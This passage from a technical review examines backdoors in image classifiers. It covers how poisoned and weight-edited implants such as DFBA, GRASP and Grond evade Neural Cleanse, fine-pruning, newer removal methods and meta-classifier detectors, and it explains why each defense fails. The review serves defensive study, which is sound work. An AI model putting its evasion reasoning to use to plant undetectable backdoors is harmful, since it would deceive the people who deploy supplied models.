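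The statistical comparison relies on a target class standing out from the rest, so it fails if the attacker plants many backdoors with different targets. In the example above, if four classes had masks of size 12, each would still have an index of about 3.8. With five, the median would fall to 36.5 and the index to about 0.7. Wang and colleagues could detect up to three backdoored classes out of ten on handwritten digits. When more classes had backdoors, the comparison failed but the searches still worked. On the traffic-sign model, the searches recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored class, and a person looking at the patterns could have recognized them.

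Finally, the method requires that gradient descent can find the trigger. The search starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and improves them step by step, so an imperfect copy of the trigger must already have some effect on the output. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the white square with a square of randomly colored pixels, and the method still detected every backdoor. But those models were trained on poisoned data, so gradient descent had also determined how they responded to imperfect copies.

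### A backdoor with no gradient to follow

DFBA, the implant that needs no data or training, breaks this assumption but satisfies the other three. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, its trigger covers 4 by 4 pixels, works on 100% of images and has a single target class.

Its first neuron responds only to near-exact copies of the trigger. An image x activates the neuron if

Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)| < λ

where the sum runs over the pixels that the trigger covers, xₙ is the image's value at a pixel, δₙ is the trigger's value there and wₙ is the neuron's weight for that pixel. Here λ is the neuron's tolerance and has nothing to do with the λ in the search.

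Suppose all 16 weights have size 1, the tolerance is 1, and pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A patch that matches the trigger exactly in 15 pixels but is black where the sixteenth should be white differs from it by 1 in total, so the neuron doesn't activate. If each pixel of a patch took a random value, the chance of activating the neuron would be at most about three in a billion. Pixels in real images aren't random like this, but activation counts on real test images are similarly low.

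A candidate that matches ten trigger pixels is closer to the trigger than one that matches five, but the neuron's output is zero for both. The gradient through the backdoor is therefore zero, and nothing directs the search toward the remaining pixels. The rest of the network still supplies gradients, but they lead to the sort of pattern that works on any clean model. The search for the target class then ends with a mask of ordinary size, like the 50 in the example.

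When an input does not activate the backdoor, the model gives the same output as a clean copy without the backdoor's neurons. Cao and colleagues prove that the gradients of that output with respect to the input are also the same. A detector that relies only on these gradients therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one.

The proof's conclusion holds only if none of the candidate triggers that Neural Cleanse tries is close enough to the real trigger to activate the neuron. It isn't enough that the defender's clean images don't activate it, because Neural Cleanse computes its gradients on images that already carry a candidate trigger. The narrow tolerance makes the condition likely to hold, but the proof doesn't rule out a starting point that happens to be close enough, and an attacker who allows more tolerance makes the trigger easier to find.

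In the experiment, Neural Cleanse detected none of five backdoored digit classifiers, even though its search could use the entire training set. With only five models, a method with a true detection rate of 45% would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. But together with the analysis, the result is good evidence that Neural Cleanse doesn't work on this implant.

Cao and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse misses the version of DFBA they adapted to survive neuron removal. Clean inputs activate that version's backdoor neurons, so the proof doesn't apply and the missing gradient can't explain the failure.

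### Large and unreliable triggers

Hong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on digit classifiers with handcrafted backdoors triggered by a checkerboard pattern. They averaged the detection rates over five runs on each model. With triggers larger than 12 by 12 pixels, the detection rate was at most 10%, while the backdoor still worked on more than 98% of images. With an 8 by 8 trigger, lowering the attack success rate to 93% reduced detection to zero. Every model's accuracy on clean images stayed above 94%.

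The result for 4 by 4 triggers is less clear. Hong and colleagues write that the attacker can reduce the attack success rate by 46%, which is odd in a passage about avoiding detection. They may have meant the detection rate, since their appendix describes giving up only 10% to 30% of the attack's success. If so, Neural Cleanse still caught a substantial share of the small triggers. If they did mean the success rate, the attacker had to give up nearly half of it. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that a small handcrafted trigger can work reliably and still evade Neural Cleanse.

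Cao and colleagues interpret the same results as a 100% detection rate for the handcrafted attack in a setting that matches their own, with a 4 by 4 pixel trigger. They took this figure from the published graph and did not rerun the test. If it is right, Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor written directly into the weights.

The table puts these results next to those for poisoned training. All of them concern handwritten digits, but the networks and trigger patterns differ.

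| Backdoor | How it got in | Trigger | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Poisoned training | 4 by 4, works on 99.90% of images | Detected |
| Wang and colleagues | Poisoned training | More than 18% of the image | Not detected |
| Hong and colleagues | Handcrafted | 4 by 4 | Detected, as Cao and colleagues read the graph |
| Hong and colleagues | Handcrafted | Larger than 12 by 12, works on over 98% | Detected at most 10% of the time |
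| Hong and colleagues | Handcrafted | 8 by 8, works on 93% | Never detected |
| Cao and colleagues | DFBA | 4 by 4, works on 100% | Detected in 0 of 5 models |

### How much of the failure is due to the implant

Handcrafted backdoors escape Neural Cleanse when the trigger is a 12-by-12-pixel square, which covers 18.4% of a digit image. Wang and colleagues had already failed to detect poisoned backdoors at almost exactly that size. The failure on large triggers is therefore a limit of Neural Cleanse, and these results give no reason to attribute any of it to direct editing.

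The same is probably true of unreliable triggers. The search requires a 99% success rate, so a poisoned backdoor that works on 93% of images would also fall short. Hong and colleagues give no Neural Cleanse results for poisoned models with matching triggers and success rates, so the comparison is indirect.

Neural Cleanse also misses other trained backdoors. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes a poisoned CIFAR-10 model whose trigger alters an image's frequencies instead of a patch of pixels. None of the model's ten classes had an anomaly index above 2. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest index on CIFAR-10 was 1.65 for a backdoor with several target classes and 0.81 for one with a single target. On a dataset with more classes, Neural Cleanse did flag the version with several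 targets, but it failed to recover the real triggers. A mask over pixels describes such triggers poorly, which may be why the search fails.

Hong and colleagues directly compared poisoned and handcrafted models once, using a different reconstruction method. They altered 16 test images step by step to push the model toward wrong answers, cut out the 4 by 4 patterns that emerged, and pasted them onto every test image. In fully connected networks, the patterns from poisoned models produced the target answer for 44% to 97% of images. Those from handcrafted models did so for 13% to 19%, not far above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

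The gap between poisoned and handcrafted models was much smaller in convolutional networks. On photos of house numbers, the patterns worked on 44% and 47% of images for the poisoned models and on 20% and 23% for the handcrafted ones. On CIFAR-10, the method failed for both kinds, with patterns that worked on 14% to 18% of images. Handcrafting therefore makes triggers harder to reconstruct in some networks, but it adds no protection where the method already fails on poisoned models.

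Hong and colleagues think that poisoned training links the trigger to the target class so strongly that many optimization paths lead to that link, whereas a handcrafted backdoor affects only a narrow range of inputs. This explanation fits another experiment, in which they made small, deliberately misleading changes to test images. The poisoned CIFAR-10 models' mistakes tended to favor the target class, but the handcrafted models' mistakes did not.

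But the handcrafted models were also more robust to those misleading changes overall. Among the fully connected house-number models, the handcrafted ones classified 37% to 39% of the altered images correctly, compared with 13% for the poisoned ones. Part of the difference in reconstruction may therefore come from gradients that are less useful throughout the network, not only near the trigger.

### Why gradient search misses some trained backdoors

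*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains the success of trigger inversion mainly by how closely an input has to match the trigger. The paper defines the trigger effective radius as the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stops the backdoor from working, averaged over many triggered images. If the radius is large, many imperfect copies of the trigger also work, and the search only has to find one of them.

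Ordinary poisoned training tends to produce a large radius. The triggers are usually simple shapes, and the trained model often tolerates more noise in the trigger than in the objects it is supposed to recognize. Across ten kinds of trained backdoor on CIFAR-10, the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse detected them.

When the radius is small, fewer starting points lead gradient descent to the trigger, so most searches settle on some other pattern. A small radius also means that even a search that comes close can step over the trigger if its steps are too large, while very small steps make the search slow and more likely to get stuck elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified piecewise linear function of one variable, a search from a random start is more likely to reach the best solution when the region around it is wider. Real networks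 have many more dimensions, so the proof explains the mechanism but doesn't predict detection rates.

Gradient shaping (GRASP) changes the poisoned training so that imperfect copies of the trigger no longer set off the backdoor. The attacker needs to control only part of the training data, not the training program or the finished weights.

Zhu and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of Neural Cleanse was 79.9% for an ordinary patch trigger and fell to 54.7% with GRASP. Results were similar on handwritten digits and small ImageNet photos. They trained only 24 backdoored models for each attack, across three datasets and four networks, so differences of a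 few points mean little.

Even without GRASP, Neural Cleanse reached an AUC of only 79.9%, well short of the perfect separation that Wang and colleagues found in their six models, although the backdoor was of the simple kind that Neural Cleanse was built to detect. If Neural Cleanse finds no backdoor in a model, that is therefore only moderate evidence against an ordinary poisoned backdoor.

Smaller steps didn't fix the problem. With three different optimizers and step sizes well below the usual range, the AUC stayed low, at around 55% for the smallest steps. Pixel, an inversion method that searches differently, did better, with an AUC of 91.8% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 backdoor and 80.2% with GRASP. It was less successful on other trained backdoors, and its AUC fell to about 63% on two of them.

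Zhu and colleagues tested the backdoors with a small radius by changing the brightness of triggered images and compressing them. For mild changes, the attack success rate stayed within about three percentage points of the ordinary backdoor's. A recipient therefore can't assume that a trigger too precise for the search to find is also too fragile to use.

DFBA has the same property in a more extreme form. Its neuron has no effect outside a small region around the trigger, whereas in a poisoned model the effect usually fades gradually. An attacker who edits the weights can set the size of that region directly, while one who poisons the data can only influence it through training. Editing the weights therefore makes the search more certain to fail, but GRASP shows that data poisoning can also bring Neural Cleanse's detection close to chance.

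### Later inversion methods

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods that try to overcome the limits of Neural Cleanse. FeatureRE addresses triggers that are hard to describe as a patch, such as a slight warping of the whole image. Such a trigger may barely alter the pixels, but it often moves the model's internal activations, or features, into a group of their own, so FeatureRE adds a condition on the features to its search. UNICORN also searches for the kind of transformation the trigger uses, to handle triggers that are neither patches nor ordinary changes in features.

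BTI-DBF trains a small network, called a generator, to alter clean images so that the features the backdoor uses change a lot and those the normal task uses change little. This avoids searching every class in turn, and because it doesn't depend on one class standing out, it can also handle backdoors with many target classes.

These methods assume less about the trigger's size and form, but a silent backdoor is still a problem for them. In a DFBA model, triggered images should be easy to tell apart by their features, because the backdoor's neurons are active only for them, but the defender has to produce such an image first. If FeatureRE or BTI-DBF works by using gradients to adjust clean images, the backdoor contributes no gradient until an altered image nearly matches the trigger. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested these newer methods on their implants, so this is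 a prediction from the design.

Trained backdoors can evade the newer methods too. Xu and colleagues built one called Grond. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, and its training spreads the backdoor across many neurons. It resisted all five model detectors in their comparison, including Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF. Here the attacker controls the training, as a dishonest supplier would, but doesn't have to write weights by hand.

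BAN may suit silent implants better. It leaves the images unchanged and searches for noise that, when added to the model's weights, activates a hidden backdoor. In the basic version of DFBA, the later neurons in the backdoor's path receive a signal of exactly zero on a clean image and have zero bias. Slightly increasing one of these biases would activate that neuron on every image, and the connections after it would amplify the result. The defender could then see the model's outputs shift toward the target class without finding the trigger.

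The noise would have to start from random values, since an inactive neuron provides no gradient for its weights either. It would also have to disturb the backdoor more than the rest of the network, or a clean model would look just as suspicious. BAN was not among the six defenses Cao and colleagues tested, so its effectiveness against DFBA is unknown.

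## Removing a backdoor by pruning and fine-tuning

A recipient can try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger or knowing whether the model has a backdoor at all. The standard method is fine-pruning, which removes neurons that barely activate on clean inputs and then trains the model briefly on clean data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) designed it in *Fine-Pruning* for customers who pay an outside firm to train a model. Their threat model allows the firm to set weights by hand, so it covers weight implants, but all the backdoors they tested came from poisoned training.

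### The procedure

The defender runs clean images through the model and records the average activation of each neuron (here, a whole filter) in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. Pruning stops when accuracy has fallen by a set amount, which was about 4% in the original experiments. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

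Suppose the layer has 100 filters. The first 60 pruned might respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them changes nothing. The next 15 might respond only to the trigger, so removing them sharply lowers the attack success rate while clean accuracy stays the same. Further pruning removes filters used for the normal task, so clean accuracy falls and the defender stops.

In the three networks Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor stopped working once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the filters. A defender without the trigger can't detect this, so the stopping rule relies on clean accuracy.

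The method is based on the premise that backdoors occupy spare capacity. If a network learns a backdoor without getting worse at its normal task, it must have had spare capacity, which should be in neurons that the normal task doesn't use. Gu and colleagues had seen triggered images activate neurons that stayed dormant on clean ones. Liu and colleagues found the same in a face recognizer triggered by sunglasses and a spoken-digit recognizer triggered by a noise pattern. Their third model was a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note.

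Pruning alone reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. But Liu and colleagues also trained backdoors into neurons that clean inputs activate, and pruning failed against these. On the face recognizer, pruning did not disable the backdoor until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%.

Fine-tuning is meant to deal with these shared neurons. Clean images activate them, so training on clean images can change them. Together, the two steps should cover every neuron a backdoor could use, because pruning removes those that clean images barely activate and fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor in the rest.

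| Backdoor | Where the attacker aimed to put it | No defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No particular neurons | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Neurons that clean inputs use | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | No particular neurons | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Neurons that clean inputs use | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | No particular neurons | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
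| Traffic signs | Neurons that clean inputs use | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The figures are attack success rates. The traffic-sign backdoor is harder to remove by this measure because it has no target class and any wrong answer counts as a success. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and sometimes raised it. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on high-end GPUs.

### Do trained backdoors really use separate neurons?

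Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, considered it implausible that a backdoor would use separate neurons from the normal task. Gradient descent reduces the total loss on clean and poisoned examples, and it does not reward keeping the two tasks in separate neurons. If a neuron that helps to recognize trucks also responds a little to the trigger, training can use it for both.

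Later measurements support the objection. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed filters one at a time from networks with six kinds of trained backdoor and recorded how much the loss rose on clean and triggered images. Some filters mattered only to the backdoor, but removing others raised both losses. Pruning these shared filters damages the model, while keeping them may leave part of the backdoor in place.

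The premise therefore describes some trained backdoors but not all. The table also suggests this, since fine-tuning alone completely removed the first face backdoor. That would have been very unlikely if the backdoor had depended on neurons that clean images never activate.

### Why fine-tuning leaves a silent neuron alone

Most of the networks in these experiments use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. For an incoming signal x, weights w and bias b, the neuron computes

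z = w · x + b, a = max(0, z)

where a is its activation. Fine-tuning changes w according to the gradient of the loss L, which the chain rule splits into three factors:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · (∂a/∂z) · x

The middle factor is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Suppose a clean image gives z = −0.6. The activation a and the middle factor are then both zero, so the whole gradient is zero. The bias gradient is zero for the same reason. The neuron's outgoing weight v doesn't change either, because its gradient is (∂L/∂o) · a, where o is the next neuron's input.

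If the trigger gives z = 0.1, the neuron activates and passes its signal on. But the defender has no triggered images to fine-tune on. If every clean image gives a negative z, fine-tuning leaves the neuron unchanged.

Fine-tuning need not remove a backdoor that relies on silent neurons, although Hong and colleagues write that it always succeeds if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to training from scratch. Training may activate a silent neuron deep in the network by changing the neurons that feed it. But a neuron in the first layer receives its input straight from the image, so changes elsewhere in the network cannot activate it.

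The DFBA implant is a path of neurons in which each neuron after the first takes input only from the one before it. Cao and colleagues prove that fine-tuning doesn't change the path's weights if no fine-tuning image activates the path. When they fine-tuned a handwritten-digit model on the entire training set, DFBA's attack success rate stayed high throughout, while that of a handcrafted backdoor fell.

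### DFBA and pruning

The property that protects the basic version of DFBA from fine-tuning should also make it easy to prune. Fine-pruning ranks the neurons of a single layer by average activation, typically in the last convolutional layer or, in a fully connected network, the last hidden layer. The backdoor's path includes a neuron in whichever layer the defender picks, and that neuron's average activation is about zero. Pruning would remove it early and break the path.

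Cao and colleagues adapted their backdoor to get around pruning. Clean images also activate the adapted backdoor's neurons, so these neurons no longer have the lowest average activations, and the model starts to lose accuracy on its normal task before the defender prunes them.

Cao and colleagues tested fine-pruning by pruning the model, allowing clean accuracy to fall by up to 5%, and then fine-tuning it on the training set. The backdoor still had a high success rate on handwritten digits and a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10.

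Clean images activate the adapted neurons, so fine-tuning can change them, and the proof no longer applies. Surprisingly, the adapted backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered digit images after 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

A likely reason is that a nonzero gradient doesn't necessarily change the weights in a way that weakens the backdoor. Training on clean images only corrects errors on clean images. If the neurons cause few of those errors, training would do little to reduce their response to the trigger. Liu and colleagues had already warned that an attacker might supply weights close to a solution that works well on the clean task but still contains the backdoor, and said they couldn't rule this out.

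The basic version is therefore proven to resist fine-tuning, but pruning should remove it. The adapted version survived both in experiments, though there is no proof that it resists either.

Cao and colleagues also suggest two checks for the basic version. A defender can look for first-layer neurons that stay at zero on all clean data, and count the weights that are exactly zero, since the edit leaves an unusual number of them. They describe another variant that passes both checks and survives fine-pruning, but it also lacks the proof. The checks are still worth running because they take little effort and an attacker may not have used the variant.

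### Handcrafted backdoors

Hong and colleagues compared poisoned and handcrafted backdoors in the same networks. To test fine-tuning, they trained each model for five epochs on the full set of test images. This reduced the success rate of the handcrafted backdoors by about 11% and that of the poisoned ones by up to 16%. Afterward, the handcrafted backdoor had the higher success rate in nine of 12 matched pairs, the poisoned one had the higher rate in one, and the remaining two pairs were tied.

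The advantage is small, at most six percentage points. Five epochs of fine-tuning failed to remove any backdoor in the comparison, even the ordinary poisoned ones, which matters more to a recipient. Every backdoor still worked on at least 82% of triggered images.

Fine-pruning has had mixed results. Hong and colleagues pruned convolutional filters until clean accuracy fell by 5%, then measured the attack success rate.

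| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned backdoor | Handcrafted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| House numbers | Random pixels | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 98% | 81% |

The handcrafted backdoors did 9 and 27 points better than the poisoned ones on photos of house numbers, but 5 to 17 points worse on CIFAR-10. Six comparisons are too few to explain why the datasets differ, and they don't support a general claim that handcrafting makes a backdoor harder to prune. Fine-pruning failed on both kinds, and every handcrafted backdoor kept a success rate of at least 81%.

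Cao and colleagues reran the handcrafted attack on CIFAR-10 and measured a success rate of 88% after fine-tuning and 84% after fine-pruning. Both figures are within the range that Hong and colleagues reported, so this result seems reproducible.

The handcrafted backdoors resist pruning and fine-tuning in different parts of the network. In the convolutional layers, Hong and colleagues avoided using filters with low activations on clean images, because pruning removes those filters first. In the fully connected layers, they made the backdoor's neurons inactive on clean images, so fine-tuning doesn't change them.

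This suggests that a defender should also prune the fully connected layers, where the silent neurons are. The experiments on convolutional networks didn't try this. Some indirect support comes from handwritten digits, where Cao and colleagues pruned a network with the same architecture Hong and colleagues used. The handcrafted backdoor's success rate fell as they removed more neurons.

### Later removal methods

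Newer methods identify a backdoor's neurons by other signs, such as unusually large weights or high sensitivity to small changes. Xu and colleagues tested nine removal methods on ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10. The backdoors they tested were DFBA and 12 trained backdoors, including their own, Grond, which resisted the newer inversion methods.

The table shows how many of those 11 had a success rate below 10% after each defense. It also shows the success rates that remained for DFBA and for Grond with 5% of the training data poisoned. Without a defense, DFBA's success rate was 100% and Grond's was 98.04%.

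| Defense | What it does | Trained backdoors below 10% | DFBA | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Removes filters that are quiet on clean data, then fine-tunes | 3 of 11 | 0.03% | 99.73% |
| ANP | Disturbs the weights to cause errors, then removes the most sensitive neurons | 7 of 11 | 9.55% | 94.01% |
| CLP | Removes filters that could amplify small input changes the most; needs no data | 8 of 11 | 9.57% | 87.89% |
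| RNP | Makes the model unlearn the clean task and recover it, then removes neurons that this exposes | 5 of 11 | 0.90% | 85.22% |
| Plain fine-tuning | Continues training on clean data | 5 of 11 | 10.10% | 94.28% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes in a way that shrinks unusually large weights | 9 of 11 | 5.24% | 80.07% |
| I-BAU | Searches for harmful input changes and trains the model to resist them | 5 of 11 | 100% | 93.92% |
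| FST | Fine-tunes while pushing the model's features away from their old values | 5 of 11 | 57.62% | 99.92% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 6 of 11 | 100% | 99.00% |

Fine-pruning was the least successful method against the trained backdoors. It left the attack success rate at 71.71% for a backdoor with an ordinary patch trigger and at 99.99% for one that blends a pattern into the whole image. This is further evidence against the premise that trained backdoors reside in neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs.

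Several of the 11 backdoors were designed to escape checks on the input or on the model's features. WaNet, for example, warps the image too slightly for people to notice, and Bpp makes a similarly faint change to its colors. ANP, CLP and RNP all reduced the attack success rate of both to below 6%. Adap-blend is designed to make triggered and clean images look alike in the model's features. RNP reduced its success rate to 1.56%, but ANP left it at 67.73% and CLP at 99.62%. Narcissus, which uses a faint trigger and leaves the labels of its poisoned images unchanged, stayed at 49% or higher under every pruning method.

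To explain these results, Xu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added. For neuron k, the measure is

TAC_k = (1/N) Σ ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖

where the sum runs over N clean images x, x′ is the same image with the trigger, and f_k is the neuron's output. In the backdoored models, a few neurons had much higher values than the rest. When Xu and colleagues removed the neurons with the highest values, they could disable all ten of the backdoors they tried this on and keep good clean accuracy. Hiding a trigger in the image or the features therefore didn't hide the backdoor in the weights.

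This requires the trigger, so it is an analysis tool rather than a defense. But it explains why methods such as CLP and FT-SAM can work without the trigger. They target the large weights or high sensitivity that such prominent neurons tend to have.

FT-SAM had the best record on CIFAR-10, but it did worse with a different network on photos from 200 ImageNet classes. There it reduced five of eight trained backdoors to below 3% and left the other three between 76% and 99%. A recipient can't assume that the best method on CIFAR-10 will also be the best on a larger task.

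### Conflicting results on DFBA

The figure of 0.03% after fine-pruning probably differs from the 100% that Cao and colleagues reported because the tests used different versions of the attack. A figure this low would be expected for the basic version, since fine-pruning removes its silent neurons first. The DFBA model's clean accuracy fell only from 88.99% to 88.96% after each of ANP, CLP and RNP, which suggests that these methods removed little besides the backdoor.

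Plain fine-tuning reduced DFBA's success rate from 100% to 10.10%, which is harder to explain because the proof implies that fine-tuning can't alter the basic version of the attack.

One possible cause is batch normalization, a component of ResNet-18 that rescales each filter's output using the average and spread of recent outputs. Fine-tuning updates these statistics without using any gradient. This could shift a neuron's effective threshold or make it active on clean images, which would violate the proof's condition. The small digit networks that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned don't use batch normalization. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two teams' implants may differ in other ways. Until someone does, the proof can't reliably predict how fine-tuning will affect a modern image network.

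The failures of I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U) are easier to understand, because both methods search using gradients and a silent backdoor provides none. But BTI-DBF(U) also left two of the trained backdoors at 100%, so the missing gradients may not fully explain the failures.

Cao and colleagues also found I-BAU ineffective. On handwritten digits, it left the attack's success rate at 100%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate to 10% but also reduced clean accuracy from 80.15% to 18.59%, making the model unusable.

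### A backdoor without prominent neurons

Grond spreads its effect over many neurons, so no single neuron stands out, and the attack's success rate stayed at 80% or higher against all nine removal methods. With less poisoned training data, the lowest success rate was 76.92%.

Even knowing the trigger didn't help much. When Xu and colleagues removed the neurons that responded to it most, clean accuracy fell too, because the normal task also relied on them. The attack resists removal because it spreads the backdoor through the network. On InceptionNeXt, FT-SAM reduced the attack's success rate to 2.37% when the backdoor wasn't spread this way, but left the full version at 92.02%.

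Grond's robustness varies by architecture. FT-SAM reduced its attack success rate to between 17% and 24% on DenseNet-121, another image network. On large vision transformers, which are closer to current models, the rate stayed above 85% whether the defense was plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM or FST.

How concentrated a backdoor is affects removal more than how it got into the weights. Most of the pruning methods nearly eliminate the basic form of DFBA, which is written directly into the weights and is highly concentrated. None of them does this to Grond, which is introduced through training and is more spread out. An attacker who edits weights directly could presumably also spread a backdoor out, but the implants tested so far don't show how well that would work.

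Liu and colleagues proposed strengthening their method by adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, because it effectively makes the weights random again, but they did not establish how much is needed. Hong and colleagues found that their handcrafted backdoors stayed more than 98% effective after they added noise or clipped the weights. When Xu and colleagues added increasing noise to a Grond model's normalization layers, clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, while the attack success rate rose from 98.04% to 99.74%. Neither test included fine-tuning after the noise, which might work better, but noise can evidently damage the normal task before it damages the backdoor.

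### Checking whether removal worked

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and clean accuracy doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. Fine-tuning sometimes brought the handcrafted models back to the accuracy of the original clean network while the backdoor still worked.

The defender can still detect some failures. If trigger inversion found a suspicious pattern before the treatment, the defender can paste it onto clean images and run them through the treated model. If the pattern still forces the target class, removal has failed. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence of success, because the recovered pattern may differ from the real trigger, and the treatment may have removed the model's response only to the recovered one.

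To find neurons that neither step has affected, the defender can also run all the clean data through the treated model and list the neurons, in every layer, that never activate. Ordinary networks have such neurons too, so finding some doesn't prove that a backdoor remains. But removing them can't change the model's answer to any of the clean images, so the defender can remove them all with no measurable loss of accuracy. This would disable the basic DFBA but would do nothing against a backdoor whose neurons activate on clean images.

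A detector that needs no trigger offers another test. Li and colleagues compare the size of each filter's weights with its importance, meaning how much the loss on clean images rises without it. In a clean model, larger filters tend to matter more, and a rank correlation ρ measures how closely the two agree. The defender then trains a copy of the model to do badly on clean images, which shrinks the filters that the normal task uses, and measures the correlation again as ρₛ. The detector flags the model if

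ρₛ / ρ ≤ δ

for a chosen threshold δ. The correlation should largely survive in a clean model and weaken in a backdoored one, whose backdoor filters don't shrink at the same rate.

In principle, a defender could calculate this ratio before and after removal. A ratio still below the threshold afterward would be a reason to distrust the model. But Li and colleagues designed the test for models as delivered, and pruning changes the filters and their importance. The test also assumes that training kept each filter's size in line with its importance. An attacker who writes the weights directly can choose their size, and Hong and colleagues deliberately kept the weights they wrote within each layer's normal range.

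A defender can also test the removal procedure by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model and checking whether the procedure removes it. If the backdoor survives, the settings are too weak. Removing it is only weak evidence that the procedure would work on another kind of backdoor, because in the experiments by Xu and colleagues the same fine-pruning settings left backdoors with success rates anywhere from 0.03% to 99.99%.

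These checks can detect a remaining backdoor, but they can't show that it is gone. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend that users who detect a backdoor replace the model with one from a more trustworthy source.

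## Training a detector on known clean and backdoored models

A defender can also train a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes other models as input, to tell clean models from backdoored ones using many labeled examples of each. The defender doesn't have to decide in advance what sign a backdoor leaves, as trigger inversion and fine-pruning require, but detection depends on the tested model's backdoor resembling those in the training examples. In practice, those have almost always come from poisoned training.

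A model with millions of weights is an awkward input, so most meta-classifiers first reduce each model to a short list of numbers, called features. Some compute the features from the model's answers to a set of queries, and others from its weights.

### Reading a model's answers

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a 2021 method, uses a model's answers to detect trojans. To check a digit reader, the defender first trains many small digit readers, some on clean data and others on data poisoned with various triggers and target classes.

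The defender then picks a few query images, say ten, which can start out as random noise. Each model returns ten class scores per query, so the ten queries turn a model f into 100 numbers:

R(f) = [f(q₁), f(q₂), …, f(q₁₀)]

The meta-classifier g reads these numbers and estimates the probability that f has a backdoor. Training minimizes

Σᵢ ℓ(g(R(fᵢ)), bᵢ)

where the sum runs over the collection, bᵢ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and ℓ is the loss on one model. MNTD tunes the queries together with the meta-classifier: gradient descent adjusts the weights of g and the pixels of the queries, while the collected models stay fixed. If clean and backdoored models answer a query in the same way, the query is useless, so training changes it until their answers differ. The finished queries need not look like digits.

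To score a suspect, the defender runs the ten queries through it and passes the 100 outputs to g. This takes very little time. It doesn't require the suspect's weights, so it also works on a model behind an online service if the service returns class scores.

Universal litmus patterns, a method from 2020, work in much the same way. The defender optimizes a set of images together with a classifier, which labels a model as clean or backdoored based on its outputs on those images.

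These queries don't have to contain the suspect model's trigger, because a well-tuned query can reveal side effects of poisoned training, such as a bias toward the target class. The method therefore depends on the backdoor affecting inputs without the trigger.

### Reading the weights

The simplest weight features are summary statistics. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, used the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of each layer's weights. Their meta-classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

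Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe several more elaborate detectors. Their report concludes TrojAI, a program on backdoor detection that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. One team skipped the summary statistics and applied logistic regression to the weights themselves. If T is the list of a model's weights, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

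p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · T + c))

where training sets the constant c and one coefficient in v for each weight. To keep the problem manageable, the team used only the 1,000 weights that best separated the clean and backdoored models in the collection.

A drawback of using raw weights is that the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same answers, but many numbers in T change position. Two networks trained from different random starting weights will hardly ever have matching neurons in the same positions.

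Sorting the weights within each layer removes this problem but discards each weight's original position. On digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector) from 0.54 to 0.87. On ResNet image classifiers from a later round, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. Those models had started from the same pretrained networks, so their neurons were still in matching positions and sorting only lost information.

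### The TrojAI results

The TrojAI test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models range from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to nine billion parameters. For the first image rounds, the team pasted invented traffic signs onto street scenes and trained networks from scratch. The triggers in those rounds were colored polygons or color filters applied to the whole image. Later rounds mostly used fine-tuned versions of public models. Text triggers were words and short phrases.

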